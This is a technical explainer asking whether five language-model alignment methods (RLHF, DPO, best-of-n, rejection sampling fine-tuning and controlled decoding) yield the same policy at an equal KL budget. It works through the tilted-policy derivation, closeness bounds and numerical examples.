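# Do different alignment algorithms converge to the same policy at equal KL budget?

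## Five alignment methods and the KL budget

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response and samples one from that distribution. In reinforcement learning, such a model is called a policy. Alignment methods start from a base policy, π0, which has usually already learned to follow instructions from human demonstrations, and shift probability from responses people dislike towards ones they like. Some methods retrain the model, while others leave its weights unchanged and filter or steer its outputs.

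With all of these methods, a model pushed hard towards high scores may lose abilities that π0 had, or settle on responses that score well but are bad. Researchers therefore ask how much a method improves the score for a given Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from π0. One might expect two methods with the same base policy, score and KL to produce the same model. Whether they do matters to a developer who aligns two models with different algorithms in the hope that they will make different mistakes. If the algorithms converge, the second model is close to a copy of the first, so its agreement is a weak check.

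### Preference data and reward

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. A preference pair records that judgement as a prompt, two responses and a label for the preferred one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset. When asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer.

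In the Bradley-Terry model, every response has a reward r, and a person prefers response A to response B with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))). A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. A reward model is a neural network, usually a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number. Developers train it to make these predicted probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. Because the formula uses only differences in reward, the labels determine the reward only up to a constant that can vary from prompt to prompt, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. The constant is harmless because adding it to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves their ranking unchanged.

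A learned reward is a proxy, which the method optimises in place of the quality we actually want, called the gold reward. Human judgements are expensive to collect in bulk, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. They could then measure both rewards throughout optimisation. The gold reward rose at first and later fell while the proxy reward was still rising, a stage known as over-optimisation.

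### What KL divergence measures

The KL divergence of an aligned policy π from π0 is the sum, over all responses y, of π(y) × log(π(y) / π0(y)). This is the average log-ratio of new to old probability over responses sampled from π. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

A three-answer model that Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, use makes this concrete. For a single prompt, π0 gives a poor answer 30% of the time, a fair one 60% and a good one 10%. Suppose alignment changes these figures to 2.7%, 70.2% and 27.1%. The three terms of the sum are then

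- poor: 0.027 × log(0.027 / 0.3) = −0.065
- fair: 0.702 × log(0.702 / 0.6) = +0.110
- good: 0.271 × log(0.271 / 0.1) = +0.270

and the KL is 0.315 nats. One term is negative, which is normal. Only the total can never fall below zero.

The value of the KL depends on its direction. Forward KL swaps the roles of the two policies and averages log(π0 / π) over responses sampled from π0. In the example it is 0.528 nats. If a policy never gives the poor answer and keeps the other two in their old proportions, its KL is log(1/0.7), or 0.357 nats, but its forward KL is infinite. A method with a KL budget in the usual direction can therefore eliminate some of π0's responses while using a modest amount of the budget, but it uses much more if it favors responses that were very rare under π0. Some commonly used statistics relate to forward KL instead. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling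 Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, show that the average log-ratio on the preferred responses in a training set approximates minus the forward KL, provided that π0 had learned to imitate those responses.

KL can be measured per token (a word or piece of a word) or over a whole response, and "KL budget" normally means the whole-response figure. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) builds on the fact that the KL between two models' whole responses equals the expected sum, over token positions, of the KL between their next-token distributions. At 0.02 nats per token, a 100-token answer has a KL of 2 nats and a 300-token answer has a KL of 6. So if two models have equal KL per token but one writes longer answers, that model has a higher KL per response.

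The KL budget is also normally an average over prompts, so two methods with the same budget can have different KLs on many individual prompts. An average of 3 nats may come from 3 nats on every prompt, or from 6 on half of them and none on the rest. Methods do distribute it differently. Best-of-n sampling barely changes the output distribution on a prompt such as "What is the capital of France?", where π0 almost always writes the same thing. Training with a single penalty coefficient tends to move the model most on prompts where the rewards of its possible answers differ most.

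### The five methods

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) needs a reward model and prompts. The model in training writes a response to each prompt, and the reward model scores it. The training code then subtracts β × log(π(y) / π0(y)) from that score, so a response that has become much more probable than it was under π0 needs a higher reward to get the same final score. An optimiser changes the model's weights to make the better-scoring responses more probable. The standard optimiser is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much one update can change the policy. A newer one, GRPO, scores each response relative to others sampled for the same prompt. Both the penalty coefficient β and the length of training affect the final KL. Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in nearly all their runs, so in those runs they controlled the final KL only by choosing when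 to stop training.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on a fixed set of preference pairs, without a separate reward model and, in its original form, without sampling during training. For each pair, it subtracts the rejected response's log-ratio log(π / π0) from the preferred response's, multiplies the difference by β, and treats the result as a difference in reward in the Bradley-Terry formula. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to maximise the probability of the observed labels. The loss is derived from the RLHF objective by substitution, and β has the same meaning in both. With a large β, a small shift in probability is enough to fit the labels, so the model stays near π0.

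The KL budget a DPO model has used cannot be read from β alone. Lambert, in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes β as setting the KL distance explicitly. That is a fair account of the solution the loss aims at, but trained models need not reach it. Rafailov and colleagues ran DPO at seven values of β on models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Under the same constraints, the smallest model ended at much higher KL than the others, and the KL kept rising within a single pass through the data.

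Best-of-n sampling involves no training. It draws n responses from π0, scores them with the reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. This still defines a policy, because each response has a definite probability of being returned. In the three-answer model, best-of-3 produces exactly the 2.7%, 70.2% and 27.1% given above. For example, it returns the poor answer only if all three draws are poor, which happens with probability 0.3³. The parameter n controls how far the policy moves from π0, and n = 1 gives π0 itself. Each answer requires n generations and n calls to the reward model.

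Rejection sampling fine-tuning begins in the same way and then writes the result into the weights. In the recipe that Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lays out, the developer picks prompts, generates several completions for each from the starting model, ranks them with a reward model, and fine-tunes on the top ones. The edition from the publisher Manning adds that the loss is the ordinary one from instruction tuning, and ranks the method among the most used and least documented in the field. The selection rule can keep the best of n or keep everything above a threshold. With a threshold, the fine-tuning target is π0 restricted to the responses that pass. Beirami and colleagues give the KL of that target as log(1 / acceptance rate), so if one response in ten passes, the target lies 2.3 nats from π0. The fine-tuned model only imitates the target, and its own KL depends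 on how well it does so. (Terminology is loose here. Gao and colleagues use "rejection sampling" as another name for plain best-of-n.)

Controlled decoding steers the frozen base model π0 as it generates text. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, train a second network, the prefix scorer, to predict the average reward an unfinished response would get if π0 completed it. At each step the decoder multiplies π0's probability for every candidate token by exp(w × predicted reward), rescales the products to sum to one, and draws the next token. The weight w controls how strongly the scorer steers π0, and at w = 0 the decoder samples from π0 unchanged. A second version samples K continuations of, say, 32 tokens from π0, keeps the one with the highest predicted reward, and repeats until the response ends. In this version K controls the strength of the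 steering, and when each block is as long as the whole response, the procedure becomes a form of best-of-K.

### The reward-KL frontier

For a given base policy π0 and reward r, the reward-KL frontier is the curve showing the highest expected reward any policy can reach within each KL budget. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) explain that a cap on KL and a penalty on KL lead to the same curve. Each cap corresponds to some penalty coefficient β, so sweeping over β traces the whole frontier. Each policy on the frontier is a tilted policy, which multiplies π0(y) by exp(λ × r(y)) and rescales, with tilt strength λ = 1/β.

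The curve rises steeply and then flattens. If rewards under π0 are normally distributed, the largest possible gain is √(2 × KL) standard deviations. At one nat, this is about 1.4 standard deviations, and doubling that gain takes four nats.

The frontier does not depend on any algorithm, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues could estimate it from samples of π0 before training anything. In their experiments on summarisation and safety, best-of-n lay on or near the frontier, while PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well short of it. This shortfall matters for convergence because many different policies below the frontier can share the same KL and reward, whereas exactly one policy sits on the frontier at a given budget.

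Researchers compare methods by KL rather than β because the effect of β depends on the scale of the reward. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the tilted policy as halving β, so a β of 0.1 under one reward model may correspond to a β of 0.5 under another, while KL is measured in the same units under both. Many experiments also replace the frontier's reward axis with a win rate, the share of comparisons in which the aligned policy's response beats one from π0, with ties counting half.

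### Why equal KL is hard to secure

The KL divergence between two neural language models cannot be computed exactly because it sums over infinitely many possible responses. Researchers usually estimate it by sampling responses from the aligned model and averaging the log-ratios. The estimate is correct in expectation but noisy in any single batch, and it can be negative even though KL itself is nonnegative.

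Amini and colleagues tested how much the choice of estimator affects the measured KL. They used DPO to make a GPT-2 model trained on film reviews write more positive ones, then drew 4,000 responses for each of 512 prompts. The plain average gave a KL of 6.76 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.16 when they used one response per prompt. Computing the next-token KL exactly at every position, instead of using only the sampled token, reduced the standard deviation to 0.11. A popular alternative, designed never to give a negative estimate, gave 6.28 nats with a standard deviation of 2.54. It is unbiased in theory, but it broke down numerically on responses that were likely under π0 but very unlikely under the tuned model. Two laboratories using different estimators could therefore report budgets half a nat apart for the same model.

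Papers usually calculate the KL of best-of-n with the formula log n − (n − 1)/n instead of measuring it. The formula gives 0.64 nats at n = 4, 3.2 at n = 64 and 5.9 at n = 1,000. Much of the literature had treated it as exact, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. It is close to the true KL when π0 spreads its probability so thinly that the n draws almost never include a repeat. In the three-answer model, repeats are common, and the formula gives best-of-3 a KL of 0.432 nats when the true figure is 0.315. Best-of-3 wins 68.3% of the time against π0. The best attainable policy wins 72.1% at 0.432 nats but only 69.1% at 0.315, so most of the apparent gap comes from the formula's error. This error always makes best-of-n look worse for its budget than it is.

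Comparing all these families requires mixing conventions for KL. Mudgal and colleagues varied the scorer weight for token-by-token decoding, and the regularisation strength and learning rate for PPO and DPO, until the runs reached comparable KL. For best-of-K they used the formula. For decoding in blocks they multiplied the formula by the number of blocks, so a 128-token answer in blocks of 32 with K = 6 counts as at most 3.8 nats. Their plots therefore combine sampled estimates with two kinds of upper bound on a single horizontal axis. The ordering they found is probably safe where the bounded methods came out ahead, since tighter figures could only help those methods, but a claim that two policies have the same KL is much less secure.

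Even if KL were measured perfectly, equal KL would not imply that two methods had changed the policy in the same ways. Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare how much optimisation different algorithms have done. A policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, such as its phrasing, which increases KL without changing the proxy or gold reward. A small, well-targeted change can also alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL.

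### Three senses of "the same policy"

"Do the methods converge?" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

In the weakest sense, two methods converge if they earn equal reward at equal KL, so that they trace the same curve on a plot of reward against KL budget. Most published comparisons test this. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025), for instance, compares a new reinforcement learning algorithm with PPO on a summarisation dataset and a dialogue dataset, varying the penalty to cover a range of budgets. The two sets of points nearly overlapped, and the remaining differences looked mostly like noise. The algorithms were therefore the same in this sense, but the plot doesn't show whether they wrote the same summaries.

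A stronger sense is the same distribution over responses, prompt by prompt. The relevant distance here runs between the two aligned policies, not from each of them to π0. The three-answer model separates this sense from the first. Score each answer by its chance of beating a draw from π0, tilt π0 by that score with λ of about 3.5, and the tilted policy has the same KL as best-of-3:

| Policy | Poor | Fair | Good | KL (nats) | Win rate |
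|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 30.0% | 60.0% | 10.0% | 0 | 50.0% |
| Best-of-3 | 2.7% | 70.2% | 27.1% | 0.315 | 68.3% |
| Tilted policy | 6.2% | 59.9% | 33.9% | 0.315 | 69.1% |

The win rates differ by less than one percentage point, which few experiments could detect. Yet the tilted policy gives the poor answer more than twice as often as best-of-3, and also gives the good answer more often. The choice between them matters little for average quality, but best-of-3 is clearly better for someone who wants the worst answer to appear less often. Beirami and colleagues also conclude from this example that the trade-off curves almost coincide while the distributions behind them can be far apart.

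In the third sense, two policies are the same if they behave the same way on prompts and tasks outside training. This covers diversity, generalisation and safety, the subjects of *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025), as well as whether two models fail on the same prompts. Identical distributions on every possible prompt would guarantee the same behaviour, but experiments match KL and reward only on a particular set of prompts, so they don't show whether policies behave the same way elsewhere. Best-of-n uses the reward model to choose a response to each new prompt, so its behaviour on unfamiliar prompts depends on how accurate the reward model's scores are there. A DPO model responds without a reward model, so its behaviour depends on how its changed weights generalise. The two could therefore agree on every training prompt and differ on a new one. Two policies with visibly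 different distributions may also fail on the same prompts, because they inherited the weakness from π0 or learned it from the same preference data.

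## The argument that equal budgets give equal policies

Equal KL does not by itself make two policies similar. Suppose a prompt has four possible answers, A, B, C and D, and π0 gives each of them 25% of the time. One aligned policy answers A or B with equal probability, and another answers C or D with equal probability. Each policy doubles the probability of two answers and drops the other two, so both have a KL of log 2 (0.69 nats) from π0, even though they never give the same answer.

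Requiring equal reward as well as equal KL doesn't make the policies agree. If A and C earn a reward of 1 and B and D earn 0, both policies earn 0.5 on average, no better than π0. But a policy that answers A or C with equal probability earns 1, also at 0.69 nats, and no other policy can earn as much within that budget. Policies that earn a mediocre reward for their KL can differ widely, so the case for convergence depends on policies earning the highest possible reward, which forces them to agree.

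### Deriving the tilted policy

Consider a single prompt. Write R(π) for the expected reward of a policy π, and KL(π ‖ π0) for its KL from the base policy. The tilted policy with tilt strength λ is

π_λ(y) = π0(y) × exp(λ × r(y)) / Z

where Z is the sum of π0(y) × exp(λ × r(y)) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. If one answer's reward is higher than another's by 1, tilting multiplies its odds against the other by exp(λ). Answers with equal rewards keep their old odds. Tilting also never removes an answer completely. When all rewards lie between −B and B, no answer's probability changes by more than a factor of exp(2λB), as *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) shows.

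To see why this policy is the best one, take any policy π and measure its KL from π_λ instead of from π0. By the definition of π_λ, the log-ratio for a response y is

log(π(y) / π_λ(y)) = log(π(y) / π0(y)) − λ × r(y) + log Z

and averaging both sides over responses sampled from π gives

KL(π ‖ π_λ) = KL(π ‖ π0) − λ × R(π) + log Z.

The rest of the argument follows from this equation and the fact that KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical.

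RLHF with a KL penalty maximises R(π) − KL(π ‖ π0) / λ, which equals (log Z − KL(π ‖ π_λ)) / λ. Since Z doesn't depend on π, the objective is highest when KL(π ‖ π_λ) is zero, which happens only when π is the tilted policy π_λ. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives essentially this proof.

The same rearrangement shows that a policy's shortfall in the penalised objective equals its KL from π_λ divided by λ. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) states this result for finite sets of answers. So in principle, a developer could calculate a trained model's distance from the tilted policy using only its average reward, its KL from π0 and an estimate of log Z. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimate Z from samples of π0. Their estimates of the attainable reward gain usually settled with fewer than a thousand samples per prompt, though they took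 more samples at large λ.

With a cap on KL instead of a penalty, choose λ so that the tilted policy uses the whole budget, Δ. The KL of the tilted policy rises continuously from zero as λ increases (its derivative is λ times the variance of the reward under π_λ). Exactly one λ therefore fits, unless the budget is so large that a policy could give only top-scoring answers. Now apply the equation to π_λ itself. The left side is zero and the KL from π0 is Δ, so

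0 = Δ − λ × R(π_λ) + log Z.

Subtracting this from the equation for π cancels log Z and leaves

KL(π ‖ π_λ) = λ × (R(π_λ) − R(π)) − (Δ − KL(π ‖ π0)).

In words, the distance from the tilted policy is λ times the reward shortfall, minus any unused budget. If π stays within the budget, the unused part is zero or more, so a negative shortfall would make the distance negative, which is impossible. No policy within the budget therefore earns more reward than π_λ. If the shortfall is zero, the distance must also be zero, so π is π_λ, and the tilted policy is the unique optimum.

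### The closeness lemma

Real methods don't hit the optimum exactly, so the argument must also cover policies that come close. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) proved in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that if a policy stays within the budget and its expected reward is ε below the optimum, its KL from the tilted policy is at most λε nats. This follows from the last equation, in which the distance is exactly λε for a policy that uses the whole budget and smaller for one that uses less.

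The three-answer model from the previous section shows the size of the effect. Best-of-3 and the tilted policy both have a KL of 0.315 nats, and an answer's reward is its chance of beating a draw from π0. The expected reward of best-of-3 is 0.0081 below the optimum and λ is about 3.5, so best-of-3 is 0.028 nats from the tilted policy.

Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation distance between two policies by √(KL / 2), with KL in nats. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of responses. For best-of-3 the bound is 0.119, so the probability of any answer or group of answers can differ by at most 11.9 percentage points. The largest actual difference is 10.3 points, on the fair answer. Because the bound depends on the square root of KL, two policies whose win rates differ by less than one point can differ by ten points in the probability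 of an answer.

Convergence depends on how far two trained policies are from each other, which can be bounded using their distances from the tilted policy. This requires total variation, which satisfies the triangle inequality, rather than KL, which does not. If both policies fall ε short, each is within √(λε / 2) of the tilted policy, so they are within √(2λε) of each other. Guaranteeing a distance of at most 0.1 requires λε to be at most 0.005. Once λε reaches 0.5, the bound is no longer informative because total variation can never exceed 1.

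### What the argument assumes

The lemma compares policies with a single tilted policy, so two methods must first have the same target. Written out in full, the argument is that they give nearly the same policy at equal KL if

- they optimise the same reward
- they use that reward on the same scale, meaning that the relative gaps between answers' scores are the same
- they measure the KL budget in the same way
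- they allot the budget across prompts in the same way
- they both come close to the highest reward available at that budget.

Each method casts doubt on a different premise of this argument. RLHF trains on the reward model's scores with a KL penalty, so its target is the tilted policy. The doubtful premise is that it uses the KL budget near-optimally, because the PPO and GRPO models that Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured fell well short of the frontier. Measurement is a smaller problem. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) describes a popular way to minimise whole-response KL by adding up the gradients of its token-level terms. That sum leaves out how an early token changes the contexts in which later tokens appear, so training may penalise something slightly different from the KL that researchers later report.

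The first premise may not hold for DPO, because DPO fits preference pairs and never uses the reward model that the other methods optimise. It can miss the target even with perfect training. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proves that when an implicit assumption behind DPO fails, the optimal RLHF policy does not minimise the DPO loss, and the two methods converge to different policies.

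For best-of-n, the main problem is the scale of the rewards. Comparing policies at equal KL cancels out a uniform rescaling, but not a change that stretches some gaps more than others. Suppose the poor, fair and good answers in the three-answer model score 0, 1 and 10. The tilted policy at 0.315 nats gives the poor answer 17.5% of the time, up from 6.2% under the earlier scores. The fair answer now scores only slightly above the poor one relative to the good one, so most of the KL budget goes to making the good answer more likely. Best-of-3 still gives the poor answer 2.7% of the time, because it uses only the ranking.

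Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) explain in *InfAlign* that training a model to imitate best-of-n is equivalent to RLHF with a different reward, the logarithm of a response's percentile among π0's responses. Best-of-n can therefore be close to optimal for that reward and still differ noticeably from the tilted policy for the original reward. Best-of-n and that tilted policy do converge in some idealised limits. Yang and colleagues proved this for text whose tokens are independent, and Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) proved it in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* for text in which each token depends on recent ones.

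Rejection sampling fine-tuning has the same difficulties because of its selection rule. If it keeps every response above a threshold, it treats a response that barely passes the same as an excellent one, which amounts to replacing the reward with a pass/fail score. Its last step, imitation, may also keep it from using the budget near-optimally, since accidental changes to the policy can use KL without raising the reward.

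Controlled decoding makes its choices token by token (or block by block), so it may also divide the budget differently within a response. For example, *Anchored Decoding* (2026) limits how far a decoder may move from a safer model, to reduce copyright risk. With a fixed cap on each token's KL, whatever the decoder doesn't use on easy tokens is lost. Say the cap is 0.02 nats per token and the response has 100 tokens, of which only ten involve a real choice. The nominal budget is 2 nats, but the decoder can use little more than 0.2. *Anchored Decoding* therefore carries unused budget forward. The tilted policy has no per-token cap, so it can use nearly all of its KL on one decisive word.

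The premise about how the budget is divided across prompts is easy to overlook because theory and practice often define the budget differently. Yang and colleagues limit the KL on each prompt separately, as do Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, but experiments usually report an average across prompts. RLHF uses a single λ for all prompts, so the KL on each prompt depends on which outputs have high rewards. In a small model with eight possible outputs, Phan and colleagues found that the same λ produced a much larger KL when the high-reward outputs were rare under π0 than when they were common.

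Suppose rewards are normally distributed under π0, with a standard deviation of 1 on one prompt and 2 on another, and the average budget is 2.5 nats. The best policy with a single λ uses 1 nat on the first prompt and 4 on the second, while the best policy with a separate cap for each prompt uses 2.5 on both. Each is optimal for its own form of the budget constraint, and their average reward gains differ by only 5%. But on the first prompt, the total variation distance between them is 0.32. Best-of-n with a fixed n is closer to the policy with separate caps, since its KL is nearly the same on every prompt where π0 rarely repeats itself. RLHF is closer to the policy with a single λ, so the two methods would produce different policies even if both worked perfectly.

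### Why the lemma weakens at large budgets

The lemma multiplies the reward shortfall by λ, which grows with the budget. A small increase in KL raises the best attainable reward by 1/λ per nat, so the frontier flattens as the budget grows. A policy far from the optimum loses noticeable reward where the frontier is steep, but very different policies can have almost the same reward where the frontier is nearly flat.

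A result from Monteiro Paes and colleagues makes it possible to quantify this without choosing units for the reward. They proved that λ times the tilted policy's reward gain over π0 equals the sum of its KL and its forward KL. So if a policy uses the full budget but misses, say, 5% of the attainable gain, its distance from the tilted policy is 5% of that sum. When rewards are normally distributed, the two KLs are equal, so the distance is 10% of the budget.

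| KL budget | Distance from the tilted policy if a method misses 5% of the gain | Most that two such methods can differ | Shortfall that keeps two methods within 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 0.1 nats | 45 points | 0.25% |
| 4 nats | 0.4 nats | 89 points | 0.06% |
| 10 nats | 1 nat | no limit | 0.025% |

The lemma gives no reason to expect two methods that both miss 5% of the gain to depart from the tilted policy in the same direction, though they might be close to each other if they did. The shortfalls in the last column are also too small for most experiments to detect. At 1 nat, 0.25% of the gain is 0.0035 standard deviations of reward, and the standard error of the average reward falls to that size only with about 80,000 sampled responses. So two curves that look identical on a plot of reward against KL are weak evidence that the policies are the same, except at very small budgets.

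With pass/fail rewards, such as those for maths problems with a checkable answer, the lemma can stop applying. Suppose π0 has 16 equally likely solutions to a problem, and eight are correct. A policy that gives only the correct solutions, all equally often, has a KL of log 2 and earns the maximum reward. With a budget of log 8, or 2.08 nats, one policy could use just two of the correct solutions and another could use a different two. Both would have the same KL and a perfect score, but they would have no solutions in common. No tilted policy has a KL this high, however large λ is, so the methods have no unique optimum to approach.

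*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses rewards whose extreme values are rare under π0, but not rare enough for Z to be finite. A policy's expected reward then has no upper limit, however small the KL budget, because putting a tiny probability on responses with enormous rewards uses almost no KL. Zhang and colleagues say that common open-source reward models mostly don't behave like this on ordinary prompts, so they created heavy-tailed rewards artificially and by attacking a reward model with chosen tokens. For most comparisons of alignment methods, the flattening of the frontier is probably the more serious problem.

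### Prompts outside the comparison

The lemma covers only the prompts on which researchers measure KL and reward. It extends from one prompt to an average over many if a single λ applies to all of them, but the conclusion is then also an average. Two policies with a mean distance of 0.03 nats over 1,000 prompts could be almost identical on every prompt, or they could be 3 nats apart on ten prompts and identical on the other 990. If those ten are the unusual requests on which a model is most likely to do harm, the average hides the most important difference between the policies.

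On prompts outside the set, the lemma places no limit on the distance at all.

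## Best-of-n against the KL-optimal policy

Best-of-n is the easiest method to compare with the tilted policy because it involves no training. π0, the reward and n determine its policy exactly, so any distance from the tilted policy comes from a difference in target, not from imperfect optimisation.

### A common class of policies

Take a single prompt, and let u(y) be the share of π0's responses that score no higher than y. The median response has u = 0.5 and the best has u = 1. Assume for now that no two responses have the same score. Best-of-n returns y if one of the n draws is y and the other n − 1 all score lower, which they do with probability u(y)^(n−1). Since y can turn up in any of n positions,

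π_n(y) = π0(y) × n × u(y)^(n−1).

This version also assumes that y almost never turns up twice among the n draws. Beirami and colleagues derive the exact version, in which the probability of y is the nth power of the probability that a draw scores no higher than y, minus the nth power of the probability that a draw scores strictly lower. In the three-answer model, this gives the fair answer a probability of 0.9³ − 0.3³ = 0.702 under best-of-3.

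The tilted policy has the same form with a different multiplier, exp(λ × r(y)) divided by a constant. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, place both in a class of policies that multiply π0(y) by a non-decreasing function of the reward and rescale. The class also includes the rule that keeps the first response whose reward is above a threshold, for which the function jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold. Every policy in the class favours responses with higher rewards, and responses with equal rewards keep the same odds against each other as under π0. The policies differ only in how fast the multiplier grows with the reward.

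### The KL and win rate of best-of-n

If y comes from π0, its percentile u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Under best-of-n, u has density n × u^(n−1), so high percentiles become more likely. The log-ratio of new to old probability is log n + (n − 1) × log u, and the average of log u under best-of-n is −1/n. The KL is therefore

log n − (n − 1)/n,

which is the standard formula. The win rate is just as easy to find. A response at percentile u beats a draw from π0 with probability u, and the average of u under best-of-n is n/(n + 1). Beirami and colleagues give a way to see this without calculus. Draw n + 1 responses from π0 and hand n of them to best-of-n. The one left over is the best of them all with probability 1/(n + 1), and otherwise best-of-n wins.

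Both formulas become upper bounds when responses can repeat. Beirami and colleagues prove that if no response has a probability above δ under π0, the KL formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ and the win rate formula by at most (n − 1)δ/2. At n = 64, the KL formula's error is below 0.1 nats if no response has a probability above about 1 in 81,000. Answers of several paragraphs probably meet this condition, but one-word answers don't.

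To find the highest win rate available at the same KL, treat the percentile u as the reward. The best policy is then π0 tilted by u, with a multiplier proportional to exp(c × u) for some constant c. Gui and colleagues work out its win rate and KL:

- win rate = 1/(1 − e^(−c)) − 1/c
- KL = c × win rate − log((e^c − 1)/c)

For n = 4, best-of-n has a KL of 0.636 nats and wins 80.0% of the time. The best policy at that KL has c of about 4.92 and wins 80.4% of the time. A threshold rule with the same KL accepts 53% of π0's responses and wins only 73.5% of the time, so belonging to the common class doesn't by itself make a policy nearly optimal. Gui and colleagues find that the gap between best-of-n and the optimum is largest at n = 2, where it is under one percentage point.

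At equal KL, a policy's distance from the optimal tilted policy is the tilt strength times the reward shortfall, as shown in the previous section. For best-of-4 this is 4.92 × 0.0040, or 0.02 nats, so the two policies are close but not identical. Best-of-4 returns a response from the bottom quarter of π0's range 0.4% of the time, compared with 1.8% for the optimal policy. It returns one from the top quarter 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the optimal policy.

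The two policies become even closer as n grows, and at n = 64 the distance between them is only 0.0001 nats. When n is large, best-of-n almost always returns responses near u = 1, where log u is very nearly u − 1. The multiplier u^(n−1) equals exp((n − 1) × log u), so it has nearly the same shape there as exp(c × u).

### Normally distributed rewards

RLHF optimises the reward model's score rather than its percentile, which changes the comparison. Suppose the scores of π0's responses are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Tilting then moves the bell curve up by λ without changing its width, at a KL of λ²/2. At a KL of 0.636 nats, λ is 1.128, so tilting raises the average score by 1.13 standard deviations, compared with 1.03 for the best of four draws. The distance between the two policies is λ times the gap between these averages, 1.128 × 0.0987, or 0.11 nats, more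 than five times the figure for percentiles.

This distance grows with n. At the KL of best-of-64, 3.17 nats, the tilted policy has λ = 2.52, so its mean reward is 2.52 standard deviations above the base policy's. The best of 64 normal draws averages 2.34. This shortfall of 0.176 standard deviations corresponds to a distance of 0.44 nats between best-of-64 and the tilted policy.

| n | KL from the base policy | Distance from the tilted policy, percentile reward | Distance from the tilted policy, normal reward |
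|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 nats | 0.02 nats | 0.11 nats |
| 64 | 3.17 nats | 0.0001 nats | 0.44 nats |
| 1,000 | 5.91 nats | under 0.000001 nats | 0.67 nats |

Best-of-n is the same policy in both of the last two columns, since it uses only the ranking. What changes is the tilted policy.

Most of the difference at large n lies in the tails. Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, point out that the variance of the reward under best-of-n shrinks as n grows, while under the tilted policy it stays the same. At n = 64 the standard deviation of the best draw is about 0.45, against 1 for the tilted policy. Here is how often each policy's answers fall in different bands of reward, measured in standard deviations above π0's mean:

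| Reward | Base policy | Best-of-64 | Tilted policy at the same KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 84.1% | 0.002% | 6.4% |
| 1 to 2 | 13.6% | 22.9% | 23.7% |
| 2 to 3 | 2.1% | 68.8% | 38.3% |
| Above 3 | 0.1% | 8.3% | 31.6% |

The upper tail differs because best-of-n can never make a response more than n times as likely as it was under the base model. At 3 standard deviations above the mean, best-of-64 multiplies a response's probability by 59, and the tilted policy multiplies it by 80. At 4 standard deviations, the multipliers are 64 and almost 1,000. The lower tail differs because best-of-64 returns a poor answer only if all 64 draws are poor.

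At equal KL, best-of-n is better for someone who worries about low-scoring answers or suspects that extremely high scores are mostly reward model errors. The tilted policy is better only for someone who trusts those scores and wants as many of them as possible.

Actual rewards are not exactly normal. Faria and Smith scored 1,024 responses from an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model to each of nine school maths problems, and the scores formed two overlapping bell curves. They saw the same pattern with all three reward models, and suspect that Bradley-Terry training causes it by pushing the scores of preferred and rejected responses apart. With a small n, best-of-n mainly selects responses from the upper cluster over those from the lower one. A larger n also selects within the upper cluster, where the calculation for normal rewards applies with fewer effective draws. If that cluster holds 20%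 of π0's responses, best-of-64 has only about 13 draws from it.

### Which reward should the comparison use?

Gui and colleagues conclude that best-of-n is essentially optimal, and they defend win rate as the measure. They argue that people's preferences show only which response is better, so any transformation of the reward that keeps the ranking would fit the same preferences. Average reward therefore has no fixed meaning, unlike win rate.

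This is correct if the better response wins every comparison. In the Bradley-Terry model it wins only some of them, and how often it wins shows how large the reward gap between the two responses is. A reward model trained on enough comparisons therefore has a meaningful scale, which RLHF uses.

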